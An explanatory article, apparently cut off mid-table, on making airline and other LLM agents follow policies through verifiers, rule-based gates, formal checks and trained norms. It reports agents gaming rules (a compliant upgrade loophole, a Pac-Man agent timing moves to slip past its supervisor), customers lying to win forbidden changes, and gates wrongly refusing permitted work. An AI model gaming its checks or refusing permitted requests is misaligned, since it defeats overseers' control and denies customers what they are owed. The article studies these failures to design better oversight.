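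Strict compliance can keep an agent from completing its task. On the rescue grid, when hazard zones didn't slow the vehicle down, an agent that ignored the norm completed all 1,000 assigned rescues, while the one with the deontic repair rule completed 811. The zones covered up to a fifth of the grid, so most of the 189 victims who weren't rescued were probably inside one. The rule clearly needs an exception, because it keeps the rescue vehicle away from the people in most danger.

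These arguments are weaker for an airline's customer-service agent, because much of this literature assumes self-interested agents that sanctions can deter. The airline's agent pays no fines, so the penalty in its planner is a number that a designer chose, and if that number is too low, no later sanction will make up for it. Penalising violations during training isn't a reliable substitute because it doesn't guarantee what the agent has learned, as Alcaraz notes.

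If an agent may break a rule for a good enough reason, customers have a motive to invent such a reason. Kang and colleagues tested agents on 20 airline tasks in which simulated customers lied about their eligibility. The plain agent made a forbidden change in 20% of trials, compared with 8.7% for the agent using PolicyGuide, which requires tool results as evidence. Neither agent was allowed to make exceptions, and an agent that could make them would probably be easier to persuade.

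Even if violations are banned, an agent can game its norms. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Upgrading a basic-economy ticket just to make the flight changeable may be an example. No step breaks the airline's policy, so a filter would accept the plan. An agent that searches for the most valuable compliant plan is likely to find it.

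For written policies, it seems better to put exceptions into the norm itself. An agent whose rule is "keep to the speed limit except in an emergency" can speed in an emergency without violating it, and people can debate and test the exception beforehand. If no exception applies and every compliant plan fails, the agent can work out a plan that breaks the rule, but it should submit the plan to someone with the authority to waive the rule. A rescue robot may not have time to wait for an answer, so it would need a ranking of norms that people agreed on in advance, with saving a life above staying out of a hazard zone.

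## How can norms be enforced when the agent calls a tool?

An agent can depart from a compliant plan at any step, so it makes sense to check each tool call again just before the harness executes it.

A verifier or a gate can check a proposed tool call before it runs. A verifier is a second model call that judges whether the proposed call complies with the policy. It can follow a conversation, but it makes the kinds of mistakes that models make. A gate is an ordinary program that allows or blocks the call under fixed rules. It applies those rules the same way every time, including any that are wrong.

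### A verifier that reads the conversation

*PolicyGuard*, from the team that later built PolicyGuide, describes a verifier that checks state-changing tool calls but not look-ups. The verifier receives the proposed call, the full policy, the conversation with its tool results, and a checklist for that tool. A model writes the checklists once per policy. The one for booking a flight includes offering travel insurance and getting a "yes" after a full summary.

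The verifier marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also writes one to three sentences about what is missing and what to do next. For example, if the agent tries to book before offering insurance, the harness removes the call and returns this advice as a tool error. The agent can then ask the customer about insurance and retry the booking.

The checklist is only a guide, and the full policy takes precedence. This is sensible, because the researchers found errors when they checked the airline checklists by hand. The checklists covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and 8 partially, and missed one, the rule against changing cabin after any flight in the reservation has been flown.

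A check based only on the proposed call can't enforce the confirmation rule. The call to book a flight is identical whether or not the customer has said "yes", so the check must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. By the researchers' count, 29 of the 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on an earlier look-up. Ten of these, including the ban on changing basic-economy flights, need only the look-up, so a program that stores tool results could enforce them without interpreting the conversation.

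### How much PolicyGuard helps

The researchers tested three models on the 50 airline tasks, using the same model as agent and verifier. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in all four trials, without the verifier and then with it.

| Model | Tasks calling for a refusal (24) | Tasks calling for a change (26) | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 | 46% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 | 72% → 78% |
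| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 | 48% → 60% |

The gains in pass^4 are 12, 6 and 12 percentage points, and 13 of the 15 additional tasks passed called for a refusal. PolicyGuard therefore made the agents much more reliable at refusing, but barely helped them complete permitted changes. Even with the verifier, GPT 5.4 failed at least one of four trials on 21 of the 26 tasks that called for a change.

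The agent can also check itself, which costs less than running a separate verifier. In one test, GPT 5.4 used the same policy and checklist to review each of its own state-changing calls before execution. This raised pass^4 by 4 points, compared with 12 for the separate verifier. The test covered only one model and one version of self-checking, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

The verifier wrongly blocked some calls and wrongly allowed others. With Gemini, it once rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer hadn't replied with the single word "yes". The agent completed that task in all four trials without the verifier, but only once with it. In another run, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a flight existed and approved the booking, which failed only because the booking system couldn't find the flight.

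PolicyGuard added about one cent to the cost of each conversation with GPT 5.4 and raised the average conversation time from 32 to 45 seconds. With Gemini, the average rose from 68 to 112 seconds. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as GPT 5.4's verifier removed nearly all the added time but halved the gain to 6 points.

### A gate built from fixed rules

NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built, turns a written policy into a gate. Each rule has five parts:

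r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The predicate is a condition that code can test, and the clause is the policy sentence behind the rule. Two of the airline rules look like this:

| Part | Basic-economy rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| id | AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 | AIR-AUTO-PRE-10 |
| type | Forbidden | Precondition |
| tools | The tool that updates flights | All six state-changing tools |
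| predicate | The cabin is basic economy | The user has confirmed |
| clause | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." | List the details and obtain an explicit "yes" |

A forbidden rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, whereas a precondition rule blocks a call until its predicate is true. The difference matters most when the gate lacks a fact. The confirmation rule is a precondition, so it blocks the change if the gate has no record of a "yes", but the basic-economy rule is a forbidden rule and lets the change through if the gate has no record of the cabin. A precondition that the gate has ruled out basic economy would close this gap.

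The gate takes its facts only from the fields in tool results and the customer's messages. It ignores anything the agent says, so the agent can't satisfy the confirmation rule by writing that the customer has agreed. Each "yes" covers only one attempt. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the retry because the agent hadn't asked the customer again. The agent then apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human colleague instead of asking for a new "yes". When the gate blocks a call, it returns the rule and its clause, but the agent may still not respond sensibly.

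### From policy text to rules

NOMOS compiles a policy in four passes:

1. Parse. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. Extract. A model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It must choose its conditions from a list that a person has prepared, with 34 predicates across the three τ²-bench domains. The compiler runs this pass five times and keeps the rules that most runs agree on.
3. Resolve. Code checks whether each candidate can work with the tools available, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
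4. Materialise. Code writes out the surviving rules with their sources and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a model. For the airline policy, it produced 79 candidates, of which 29 (36.7%) had structural defects:

| Defect | Candidates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | Rejected |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | Rejected |
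| Has a condition that no airline tool can ever satisfy | 5 | Rejected |
| Demands the customer's confirmation for look-ups | 5 | Repaired |

The compiler rejected three more candidates because too few runs had proposed them, and it merged 42 duplicates, leaving ten rules. Most of the drop from 79 to 10 therefore comes from running the extraction five times, so the defect rate is a better measure of how often the model got a rule wrong.

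Yu and colleagues also tried skipping all the checks on a separate set of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules couldn't function. Stronger models don't remove the problem. One airline rule from a frontier model required authentication before any tool call, but the airline domain has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call the agent made.

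### Rules that went wrong

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two look-ups that find the user ID, so the agent couldn't have authenticated anyone and every conversation would have stalled.

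The third pass catches this error with simple set arithmetic. Let T be the set of tools that a rule guards, and Enable(p) the set of tools that can satisfy its condition p. The compiler replaces T with

T \ Enable(p)

This removes the two look-ups from the rule and leaves the rest in force. Four of the 53 retail candidates needed this repair. But the compiler checks each rule separately, so two rules can still create a deadlock if each blocks the tool the other needs.

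The second error was in a trial version for the telecom domain. The policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule still passed every structural check because its tool and its condition both exist and fit together.

Yu and colleagues find such errors by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent had no gate. They count how many calls each rule would have blocked in the runs that the benchmark scored as successes. The billing rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition also guarded the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls, so the fault lay in applying the condition to payment requests.

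The replay flags a pairing only if it refuses at least 90% of calls, so it can miss rules that wrongly refuse a smaller share, such as the basic-economy rule. The airline uses one tool to change both flights and cabins, and its policy lets basic-economy customers change cabin. The rule blocks that tool for every basic-economy ticket, so it also blocks permitted upgrades. Yu and colleagues confirmed four false refusals of this kind. The rule happens to close the upgrade loophole that Cao found, but only by blocking these permitted upgrades too.

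### What the fall in violations means

Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand to measure violations, because using the gate's own rules would have made the test circular.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
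| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline violation rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, but the number of state-changing calls also fell by two-thirds. That number excludes the 226 attempts that the gate refused, because the harness never executed them. The 2.6% therefore covers only the changes the agent made, and doesn't measure how often it tried to break a rule or how much permitted work it completed. For example, a gate that blocked everything except one harmless change would have a violation rate of zero.

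The rise in pass^1 is weak evidence against this worry because many of the airline tasks call for a refusal. PolicyGuard counts 24 such tasks out of 50, so an agent that never changed a booking could pass up to 48% of them. When Yu and colleagues ran the same gate with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations and still scored 46.8%, up from 22.8% without the gate. The gate clearly prevented a lot of damage, but the scores don't show that it helped the agent give customers what they were entitled to.

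The retail result is better evidence that a gate can cut violations without stopping the agent's work. The agent made almost as many changes as before, violations fell by more than three-quarters, and the small drop in pass^1 could be chance. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 were violations of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. A gate can't enforce a clause that is missing from its rules, and its output doesn't reveal the omission.

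### Choosing between a verifier and a gate

Yu and colleagues also built their own version of PolicyGuard and ran it on the same airline tasks. This verifier scored 47.2% on pass^1 and 38.0% on pass^5, compared with 47.6% and 32.0% for the gate, and both differences could be due to chance. The verifier made 347 model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21 to 37 seconds. The gate made no model calls and took about three microseconds per decision. When the verifier ran on a local model, its pass^5 fell to 16.0%, so a company that can't send its conversations to an outside provider has a stronger reason to prefer a gate.

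The two designs fail in different situations:

| Situation | Verifier | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has looked up a basic-economy ticket and tries to change the flight | Should block, but could misjudge | Always blocks |
| The agent tries the change without looking up the ticket | Can block and tell the agent to look it up | The compiled rule lets it through |
| A basic-economy customer wants only a better cabin | Can tell this from a flight change | The compiled rule blocks it |
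| The customer agrees in unusual words | Usually understands | Depends on what its code recognises |
| The customer gives one "yes" for two changes | Depends on how it reads the policy | Blocks the second |

The gate's second and third failures are faults in these particular rules, and an engineer could fix both after someone notices them. An engineer can read a gate's rule and correct it once, whereas a verifier may make a different mistake in the next conversation.

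It would make sense for an airline to use both a gate and a verifier. The gate could enforce the rules that depend on database fields, such as fare class and the number of passengers, and the verifier could judge compliance with the rest. *PolicyGuard* mentions adding deterministic checks to the verifier but doesn't test the combination.

### Other ways to turn a policy into checks

ToolGuard compiles each policy into Python functions that run before a tool does. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025), a model matches policy clauses to tools and writes examples of requests that comply with each clause or break it. The examples become tests, and the model rewrites each function until the function passes them or the attempts run out. A function can read the call's arguments and the chat history. It can also look up other information,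 which would fix the gap in the basic-economy rule because the function could check the fare class even if the agent hadn't.

On 22 airline tasks from the original τ-bench in which the customer asks for something forbidden, ToolGuard raised pass^1 from 45.0% to 68.5% and pass^10 from 22.7% to 50.0%. Because every task involves a forbidden request, the scores give little evidence about whether ToolGuard also blocks permitted ones. Its automatically generated functions passed on average 75% of a separate set of human-written tests. Langflow offers the method as a component for building agents, called *Policies (Beta)*.

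ToolGuard did worse in the PolicyGuard experiments. It raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 from 46% to 52%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 44%, largely by blocking permitted changes. *PolicyGuard* describes ToolGuard's functions as unable to see the conversation. But Zwerdling and colleagues list the chat history among the functions' inputs, and Kang and colleagues later described ToolGuard as able to use it, so the comparison may understate how well the design can perform.

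VeriGuard adds a mathematical proof. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write both a policy function p and a formal contract:

{C_pre} p {C_post}

Under the contract, if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post will hold afterwards. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the contract, and the model revises the function if the proof fails. VeriGuard made every decision correctly in a test of who may see which hospital records, and 95% to 97% of decisions correctly in a test of which users may do what on websites.

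The proof leaves two gaps. A model wrote the contract, so a person still has to check that it matches the policy, because a contract for the reversed billing rule could be proved just as easily. A model also reads the agent's data at run time and fills in the function's arguments, and a wrong argument can make the function return the wrong decision.

FORGE uses Datalog, a language for database queries. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep a graph of messages, tool calls and results that records which events may have influenced which. Their example of an approval rule is one line:

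```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

FORGE can block a protected tool call that has no approval. Because its graph can cover several agents, a rule can also require that approval came through a certain chain of people or agents. People can write the rules by hand or have a model translate them from ordinary language. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the success rate on six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%, an impressive gain but on very few tasks. FORGE is still weak at handling conversation. *PolicyGuard* notes that its published airline rules search messages for listed keywords, so they can miss a customer who agrees in other words.

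AgentSpec is a small language for rules that people mostly write themselves. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give an example for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A rule can require the agent to ask the user before transferring money to someone who isn't a family member. Rules can also make the agent stop, take a different action, or have the model reconsider. This is more flexible than only blocking the call. For example, an airline's agent could ask the user to confirm an action if they haven't yet said "yes".

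The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots. About 96% of what those rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Missing rules were therefore a bigger problem than wrong ones, and a company that tests only whether its gate blocks too much won't find the missing rules.

### Norms that a gate can't express

Some norms concern what the agent says. The airline policy forbids subjective recommendations and tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer asks for it. An agent can break both rules without calling a tool, so checks on tool calls can miss these violations. PolicyGuard has the same limitation, since it doesn't run when the agent only promises a refund.

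Even the confirmation rule is partly about what the agent says, since the agent must list the details of a change before the customer says "yes". Code can look for the "yes", but it can't reliably check whether the agent listed the details, so Yu and colleagues left that requirement out of their hand-written rules. The gate might therefore allow a change when a customer agrees to "the change we discussed" without knowing the price.

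Gates also fail to catch duties the agent omits, such as a required transfer to a human colleague, as Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge. A harness could catch some omissions by holding back the agent's closing message until the agent has made certain calls, as Hermes does when code is untested. This works only if the records show that the duty applies. It can also fail because the customer may leave before the agent tries to close the conversation.

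Vague standards are the hardest to enforce with a gate. Every NOMOS condition needs code that returns true or false, and nobody can write such code for "be tactful with a bereaved traveller". FORGE partly addresses this by letting a rule call a classifier, which could be a model trained to recognise tactless messages. The rule would then determine what happens to any message the model classified as tactless, though the model would carry the same risk of error as a verifier.

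## Should norms sit in a separate module or in the model itself?

Gates and verifiers check only the result of an agent's decision-making and leave the process unchanged. Some researchers would go further and add a separate norm module that guides the agent before it chooses. Others think norms have to be part of all the agent's deliberation. The companies that develop language models train norms into the model itself.

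### GRACE and the flattening problem

Jahn and colleagues make the case for separation. In the basic agent loop, a single function π turns the agent's state into an action, so it has to pursue the goal, apply the norms and settle any clash between them. They call this the "flattening problem" and trace four weaknesses to it:

- Opacity: nobody can tell from π whether the agent refused a request because of a norm or because refusing suited its goal.
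- Brittleness: norms that exist only implicitly in π tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.
- Lack of contestability: someone harmed by a decision has no stated norm to challenge.
- Difficulty of verification: a tester has to examine the whole of π, because no smaller part contains the norms.

Their design, GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), divides the work of π among three modules:

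Φ = MM(o_t)

a_prop = DMM(Φ, o_t)

a_t = Guard(a_prop, Φ, o_t)

The Moral Module (MM) derives Φ, the set of permissible action types, from the observation o_t. The Decision-Making Module (DMM) contains the original agent, which may be a language model, and proposes the permissible action that best serves its goal. The Guard allows the action if its type is in Φ. Otherwise, it blocks the action and can request another. Outside the system, a Moral Advisor (a user, a committee of experts or some other authority) watches what the agent does and corrects it.

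Φ contains "macro action types". A primitive action is a single operation, such as dialling a number. A macro action is a sequence of primitive actions together with the situations they lead to. A macro action type is a description that many such sequences fit, such as "report the risk of harm". Jahn and colleagues use types because norms are mostly about them. For example, people have reason to respect privacy rather than to avoid one particular string of words.

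The Moral Module has to use explicit logic, which Jahn and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Horty. Each rule specifies a fact that counts as a reason for a type of action, and a ranking determines which reason takes priority when two conflict. The other reason stays in the module and can take priority in other cases.

### One pass through the therapy example

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It should protect sensitive data, and it should follow the patient's explicit wishes, which rank higher. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Jahn and colleagues follow the message through the system:

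1. The Moral Module classes the patient's location as sensitive and finds no explicit wish, so the only type of action it permits is protecting the location.
2. The Decision-Making Module can't alert the emergency services without revealing the location, so it proposes to do nothing.
3. The Guard confirms that doing nothing reveals nothing, and lets it pass.
4. The Moral Advisor objects that the agent should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable.
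5. The Moral Module had never permitted reporting, so the fault lay in its rules. It adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule.

A second message is the same except that the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, so all three rules apply. Reporting outranks privacy, but there is no ranking between reporting and following the patient's wish, so the Moral Module permits both and the Decision-Making Module chooses. In the example, it proposes a call to report the risk. The Guard could still reject the call if the number didn't belong to an emergency service.

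The design is attractive because someone can trace the first failure to a missing rule and repair it. But the Decision-Making Module gets the hardest conflict in the example and may settle it partly by its own goal, even though GRACE was supposed to separate norms from goals. The new ranking is also very broad for something learned from one case. Reporting now outranks privacy whenever harm is foreseeable, however slight the harm, until the advisor objects again.

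### What researchers have built and tested

The therapy assistant doesn't exist, but Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for language models and one for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They are developing a full version and have yet to measure how much the norms slow or limit the agent, how reliably it complies with them in new situations, or how well it takes advice from real people.

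Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tested an earlier version in a small simulated world where the agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet someone on the bridge, and someone else may fall into the water. A program with fixed rules acted as the advisor and taught the agent that rescuing people takes priority over not pushing anyone off the bridge. The agent delivered the package in all 1,000 test runs. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 of them, and the agent carried out a rescue each time. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, which were exactly the runs in which its two duties conflicted and the ranking put rescue first.

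A rival agent did better after training on a single score that combined delivering, rescuing and not pushing. It made 874 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still arrive in time. It also learned where the other person always fell in, and waited there. The reason-based agent turned to rescuing only after the fall, and had often finished its delivery by then.

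Dargasz counts the rival agent's success as overfitting, because it depended on the details of one map, and argues that an explicit ranking keeps a person in control of the priorities. The overfitting objection is fair when applied to waiting at the right spot, but less convincing when applied to letting someone step aside, which any sensible rescuer would do. The two agents were also never compared in a less predictable world, because the method behind the rival doesn't work there.

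### The case for weaving norms in

Kammler, Mellema and Dignum argued in *Agents dealing with Norms and Regulations* (2022) that norms "cannot just be added as a module". They design agents for simulations of society, which policymakers could use to predict how people would respond to a new rule. In one of their examples, someone is going to a bar with colleagues after work. To respect the norm against drinking and driving, they may leave the car at home in the morning, hours before the norm applies. A module that checked only the drive home would run too late to help with the plan.

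Their longer example is a pandemic rule that limits the number of guests in a restaurant. A simulation that treats the rule only as a restriction predicts that the restaurant loses income and eventually goes bankrupt. In Kammler and colleagues' account, the owner instead tries to save money by putting cheaper meat into dishes with a lot of sauce and spice. Some guests start to reserve tables, while a group of regulars carries on out of habit. Guests who care most about sustainability stop coming once they hear about the meat. The owner eventually lets in a few guests too many, because the owner values making money more than the safety the rule promotes.

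In Kammler and colleagues' design, norms influence the agent's goals, plans and actions. The agent reuses stored plans in familiar contexts, which gives it habits, and forms a new goal and plan in unfamiliar ones. If the plan breaks a norm, the agent compares the values the norm serves with its own and decides whether the violation is acceptable. Kammler and colleagues had not yet implemented the design. It is also meant to reproduce human behaviour, including norm violations, and an airline would not want an agent that overbooked a flight for the restaurant owner's reasons.

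The argument about planning still applies to an airline's agent, whose cancellation can make a later booking impossible. But that argument doesn't require spreading the norms throughout the model. Kammler and colleagues criticise an earlier simulation in which norms existed only through their effects on agents' needs, so anyone who wanted to change one had to inspect every part of the model it might affect. Their own design writes each norm as a separate record, with the people it covers, its context, its deadline and the punishment for breaking it. This design differs less from that of Jahn and colleagues than it seems to, since both store norms explicitly and GRACE also informs the agent before it chooses. They differ in how far ahead a norm can apply. Dargasz's agent, at least, responded only to facts that already held.

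### Adding norms after training or during it

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) measured the effect of adding norms after an agent has been trained. At each step, a "normative supervisor" outside the agent translates the situation and the norms into a logic of obligations, and a theorem prover works out which available actions comply. The supervisor removes the others. If no action complies, it keeps those that break the fewest norms.

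However, the agent doesn't take the supervisor into account when it plans. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route includes a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance and makes it turn round. If the road leading there is one-way, the car has to break one rule or another. Dargasz found the same problem in a world with two bridges, one permanently blocked by a person. An agent trained without its norm filter learned the shorter route over the blocked bridge. Once the filter was turned on, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and made none of its 1,000 deliveries. An agent trained with the filter took the other bridge and made all 1,000.

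Neufeld also tried to teach the norms during training by having the supervisor penalise violations. The test used a miniature version of Pac-Man with a norm against eating the ghost.

| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Norms in training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Norms in training, plus supervisor | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Training cut violations by about five-sixths, and the supervisor removed nearly all the rest. With the supervisor alone, the agent complied but played much worse. The two methods worked best together in these games because training taught the agent to plan around the norm and the supervisor caught what training missed.

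In another experiment, Neufeld had the supervisor remove forbidden moves during training instead of penalising them, and kept it on afterwards. The agent still ate 0.138 ghosts per game, yet the supervisor reported no violations. A ghost becomes edible when Pac-Man eats a power pellet. The agent had learned to reach the pellet at the same moment as the ghost, so the ghost became edible and was eaten within a single step, too quickly for the supervisor to foresee. A company that trained a language model against its own gate might likewise teach the model where the gate's gaps are.

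Training also failed to distinguish lesser violations from worse ones. In another game, a merchant had to avoid dangerous places and to negotiate if it ended up in one. The supervised merchant negotiated, but the trained one fought because both choices brought the same penalty in a dangerous place.

All these agents are much simpler than language models, which can read why a call failed and try something else. A late filter should therefore harm language models less, but they don't always recover well. The airline agent, for example, responded to NOMOS's refusal with an apology and a transfer.

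### Norms in the model's training

For language models, the training approach starts from a document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses. The document is mostly principles, but it also contains hard constraints, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons.

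Anthropic had published an earlier version in May 2023. It rewrote the document partly because Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new document is 84 pages long and covers Anthropic's mainline, general-purpose models. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic tries to instil values by explaining the reasons for them. Jahn and colleagues also prefer reasons to rigid rules and call Anthropic's general method promising, but they object that the reasoning still happens inside a black box. They want the reasons in a form that people can inspect.

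OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company describes as a public framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The company says it has revised the Spec in response to outside feedback (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

Training a norm into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) has an advantage over putting it in the agent's input, because the harness can't lose a norm that is in the weights. That would explain why, in Chen's experiments, compaction did so little harm to rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway. Training can also teach a model how to rank other people's norms, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models.

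Training can't give a model every norm it needs, however. An airline can't expect a model to have learned its refund policy in training, and even if the model had learned it, it would be wrong once the policy changed.

### Stating a norm and following it

A document shows what a company intends, and a model that has learned it well may be able to explain every line, but neither guarantees that the model complies when it acts. A model can classify an act as harmful when asked and still do it during a task.

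Sometimes the gap arises because the model doesn't notice that a norm applies. Recent models know everyday norms well, but the planners in Zhao and colleagues' household scenes usually failed to follow unstated ones. Unlike a direct question, a task doesn't point the model to the norm, so the model has to spot it among everything else. In other cases the model can recognise the problem but still pursues the goal, and better knowledge of norms won't fix that.

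Separation can help with both, even if the separate part is another copy of the same model, because a verifier is asked about the norm directly and does not also have to finish the task. In the PolicyGuard experiments, a separate verifier helped the airline agent more than self-review did, which fits the idea that the model's judgement is more useful when the model is not also carrying out the task.

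### Who describes the action?

A separate module still needs a description of what is happening. The philosopher Donald Davidson observed that the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder, and Jahn and colleagues cite this point because norms apply to only some of these descriptions. The Guard can check a telephone number against a list, but to check whether a message "respects the patient's wishes", it has to interpret the message.

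The facts that go into the Moral Module raise the same difficulty. The patient in the example says outright that he will hurt himself, but many people would only hint at it. A list of keywords would miss the hints. A language model would catch more of them, and Jahn and colleagues allow for neural networks that interpret what the system observes. The module's conclusions then depend on how accurate that interpretation is. If the same model is also carrying out the task, its interpretation may be biased towards whatever allows the task to be completed.

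Even when a system has the right facts and rules, its parts can interpret a rule differently. In Dargasz's system, the advisor treated stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, but the agent learned from a reward that penalised only pushing someone off. The agent therefore stepped onto the bridge, and the advisor criticised it even though its reasoning matched the advisor's exactly.

This weakens the case for GRACE but does not defeat it. If a system records "foreseeable harm: no" before it applies its rules, a reviewer can see whether the model misread the message or the rules were wrong, and correct one without changing the other.

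### Who can inspect, contest and change the norms?

In a layered agent, different norms can sit in different places. General norms that rarely change, such as honesty, are suited to being trained into the model. An organisation's policy has to be in the agent's input, where it can influence plans. Clauses of the policy that a program can test can also go into a gate. Where a norm sits also affects who has power over it.

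| Where the norm is | Who can read it | How it changes | What an affected person could challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Nobody directly, though anyone can read a published document behind it | The developer trains the model again | The document |
| Policy text in the input | Whoever runs the agent, and the public if they publish it | Someone edits the text | The clause |
| A gate or GRACE's Moral Module | Anyone with access to the rules | An engineer edits a rule, or an advisor corrects it | The rule, its rank and the facts behind the decision |

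The approach in the top row gives outsiders the least control over the norms. Neufeld notes that a trained agent retains nothing of the original norms except an estimate of how likely its actions are to lead to violations. To change the norms, the developer has to retrain the agent, whereas the supervisor can take a new rule immediately. Anthropic has released its constitution under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text, but an airline that disagrees with a passage can't change what the model has already learned from it. The airline can only add its own instructions and checks.

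Explicit rules are easier to contest in principle, but someone has to hear the complaint. In GRACE, the Moral Advisor always has the final say. Jahn and colleagues leave open who should fill that role, and acknowledge that the quality of the rules depends on the quality of the advice. If the airline makes itself the Moral Advisor, a customer who objects to a refusal has to appeal to the party that wrote the rule.

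Alcaraz proposes a design that represents more stakeholders. A learning agent trains under several advisers, each of which argues for one stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police. A symbolic program weighs their arguments and decides whether a norm applies in the situation, and the agent learns from these decisions. People can inspect the arguments behind each decision, but not what the agent has learned from it.

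## How can a norm-following agent be tested?

The share of tasks an agent completes is the usual measure of its performance, but a poor guide to whether it follows norms. An agent can reach the right result by a forbidden route, such as changing the correct flight without asking the customer first. It can also pass tests by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passes, the database should stay unchanged and the agent doesn't have to tell the customer anything specific, so doing nothing gets the same score as a proper refusal.

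Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for forbidden steps in τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. A judge model, also GPT-5, compared each agent's actions with the policy, and its statements with the policy, the tool results and the calls it had made. It also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Across the models and domains, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed at least one check. When those runs no longer counted as successes, pass^4 fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, and the models' ranking changed. The failures included ignoring a customer's question, so not all of them were breaches of policy.

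### Six measures and three invented agents

A fuller test needs several measures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, define three of the six below for their benchmark, MAC-Bench. They start with how badly a single run i broke the rules:

Violation(i) = Σ w_r · v_{i,r} / Σ w_r, summed over the rules r that apply

Here v_{i,r} is 1 if the run broke rule r and 0 otherwise, and w_r is the rule's severity.

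- Success rate (SR) is the share of runs that reach the correct result.
- Compliance rate (CR) is 1 minus the average of Violation(i) over all runs.
- Compliance-weighted success rate is CSR = SR × (1 − α(1 − CR)), where α sets the cost of breaking rules. With α = 1, it is simply SR × CR.
- Violations per state-changing call is the share of those calls that broke a rule, which is the measure Yu and colleagues used for NOMOS.
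- Wrongful refusals are the share of permitted requests that the agent turns down.
- Omitted duties are the share of required acts that the agent fails to perform.

Suppose three airline agents each handle the same 100 conversations. The customer wants a permitted change in 60 of them and a forbidden one in the other 40. In 20 of those 40, the policy also requires the agent to transfer the customer to a human.

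The hasty agent makes all 60 permitted changes, 30 of them without getting the customer's "yes". It also makes 10 forbidden changes and omits 10 transfers. The idle agent does nothing. The careful agent makes 45 permitted changes, three of them without a "yes", and wrongly refuses the other 15. It also makes two forbidden changes and omits two transfers.

| Measure | Hasty | Idle | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
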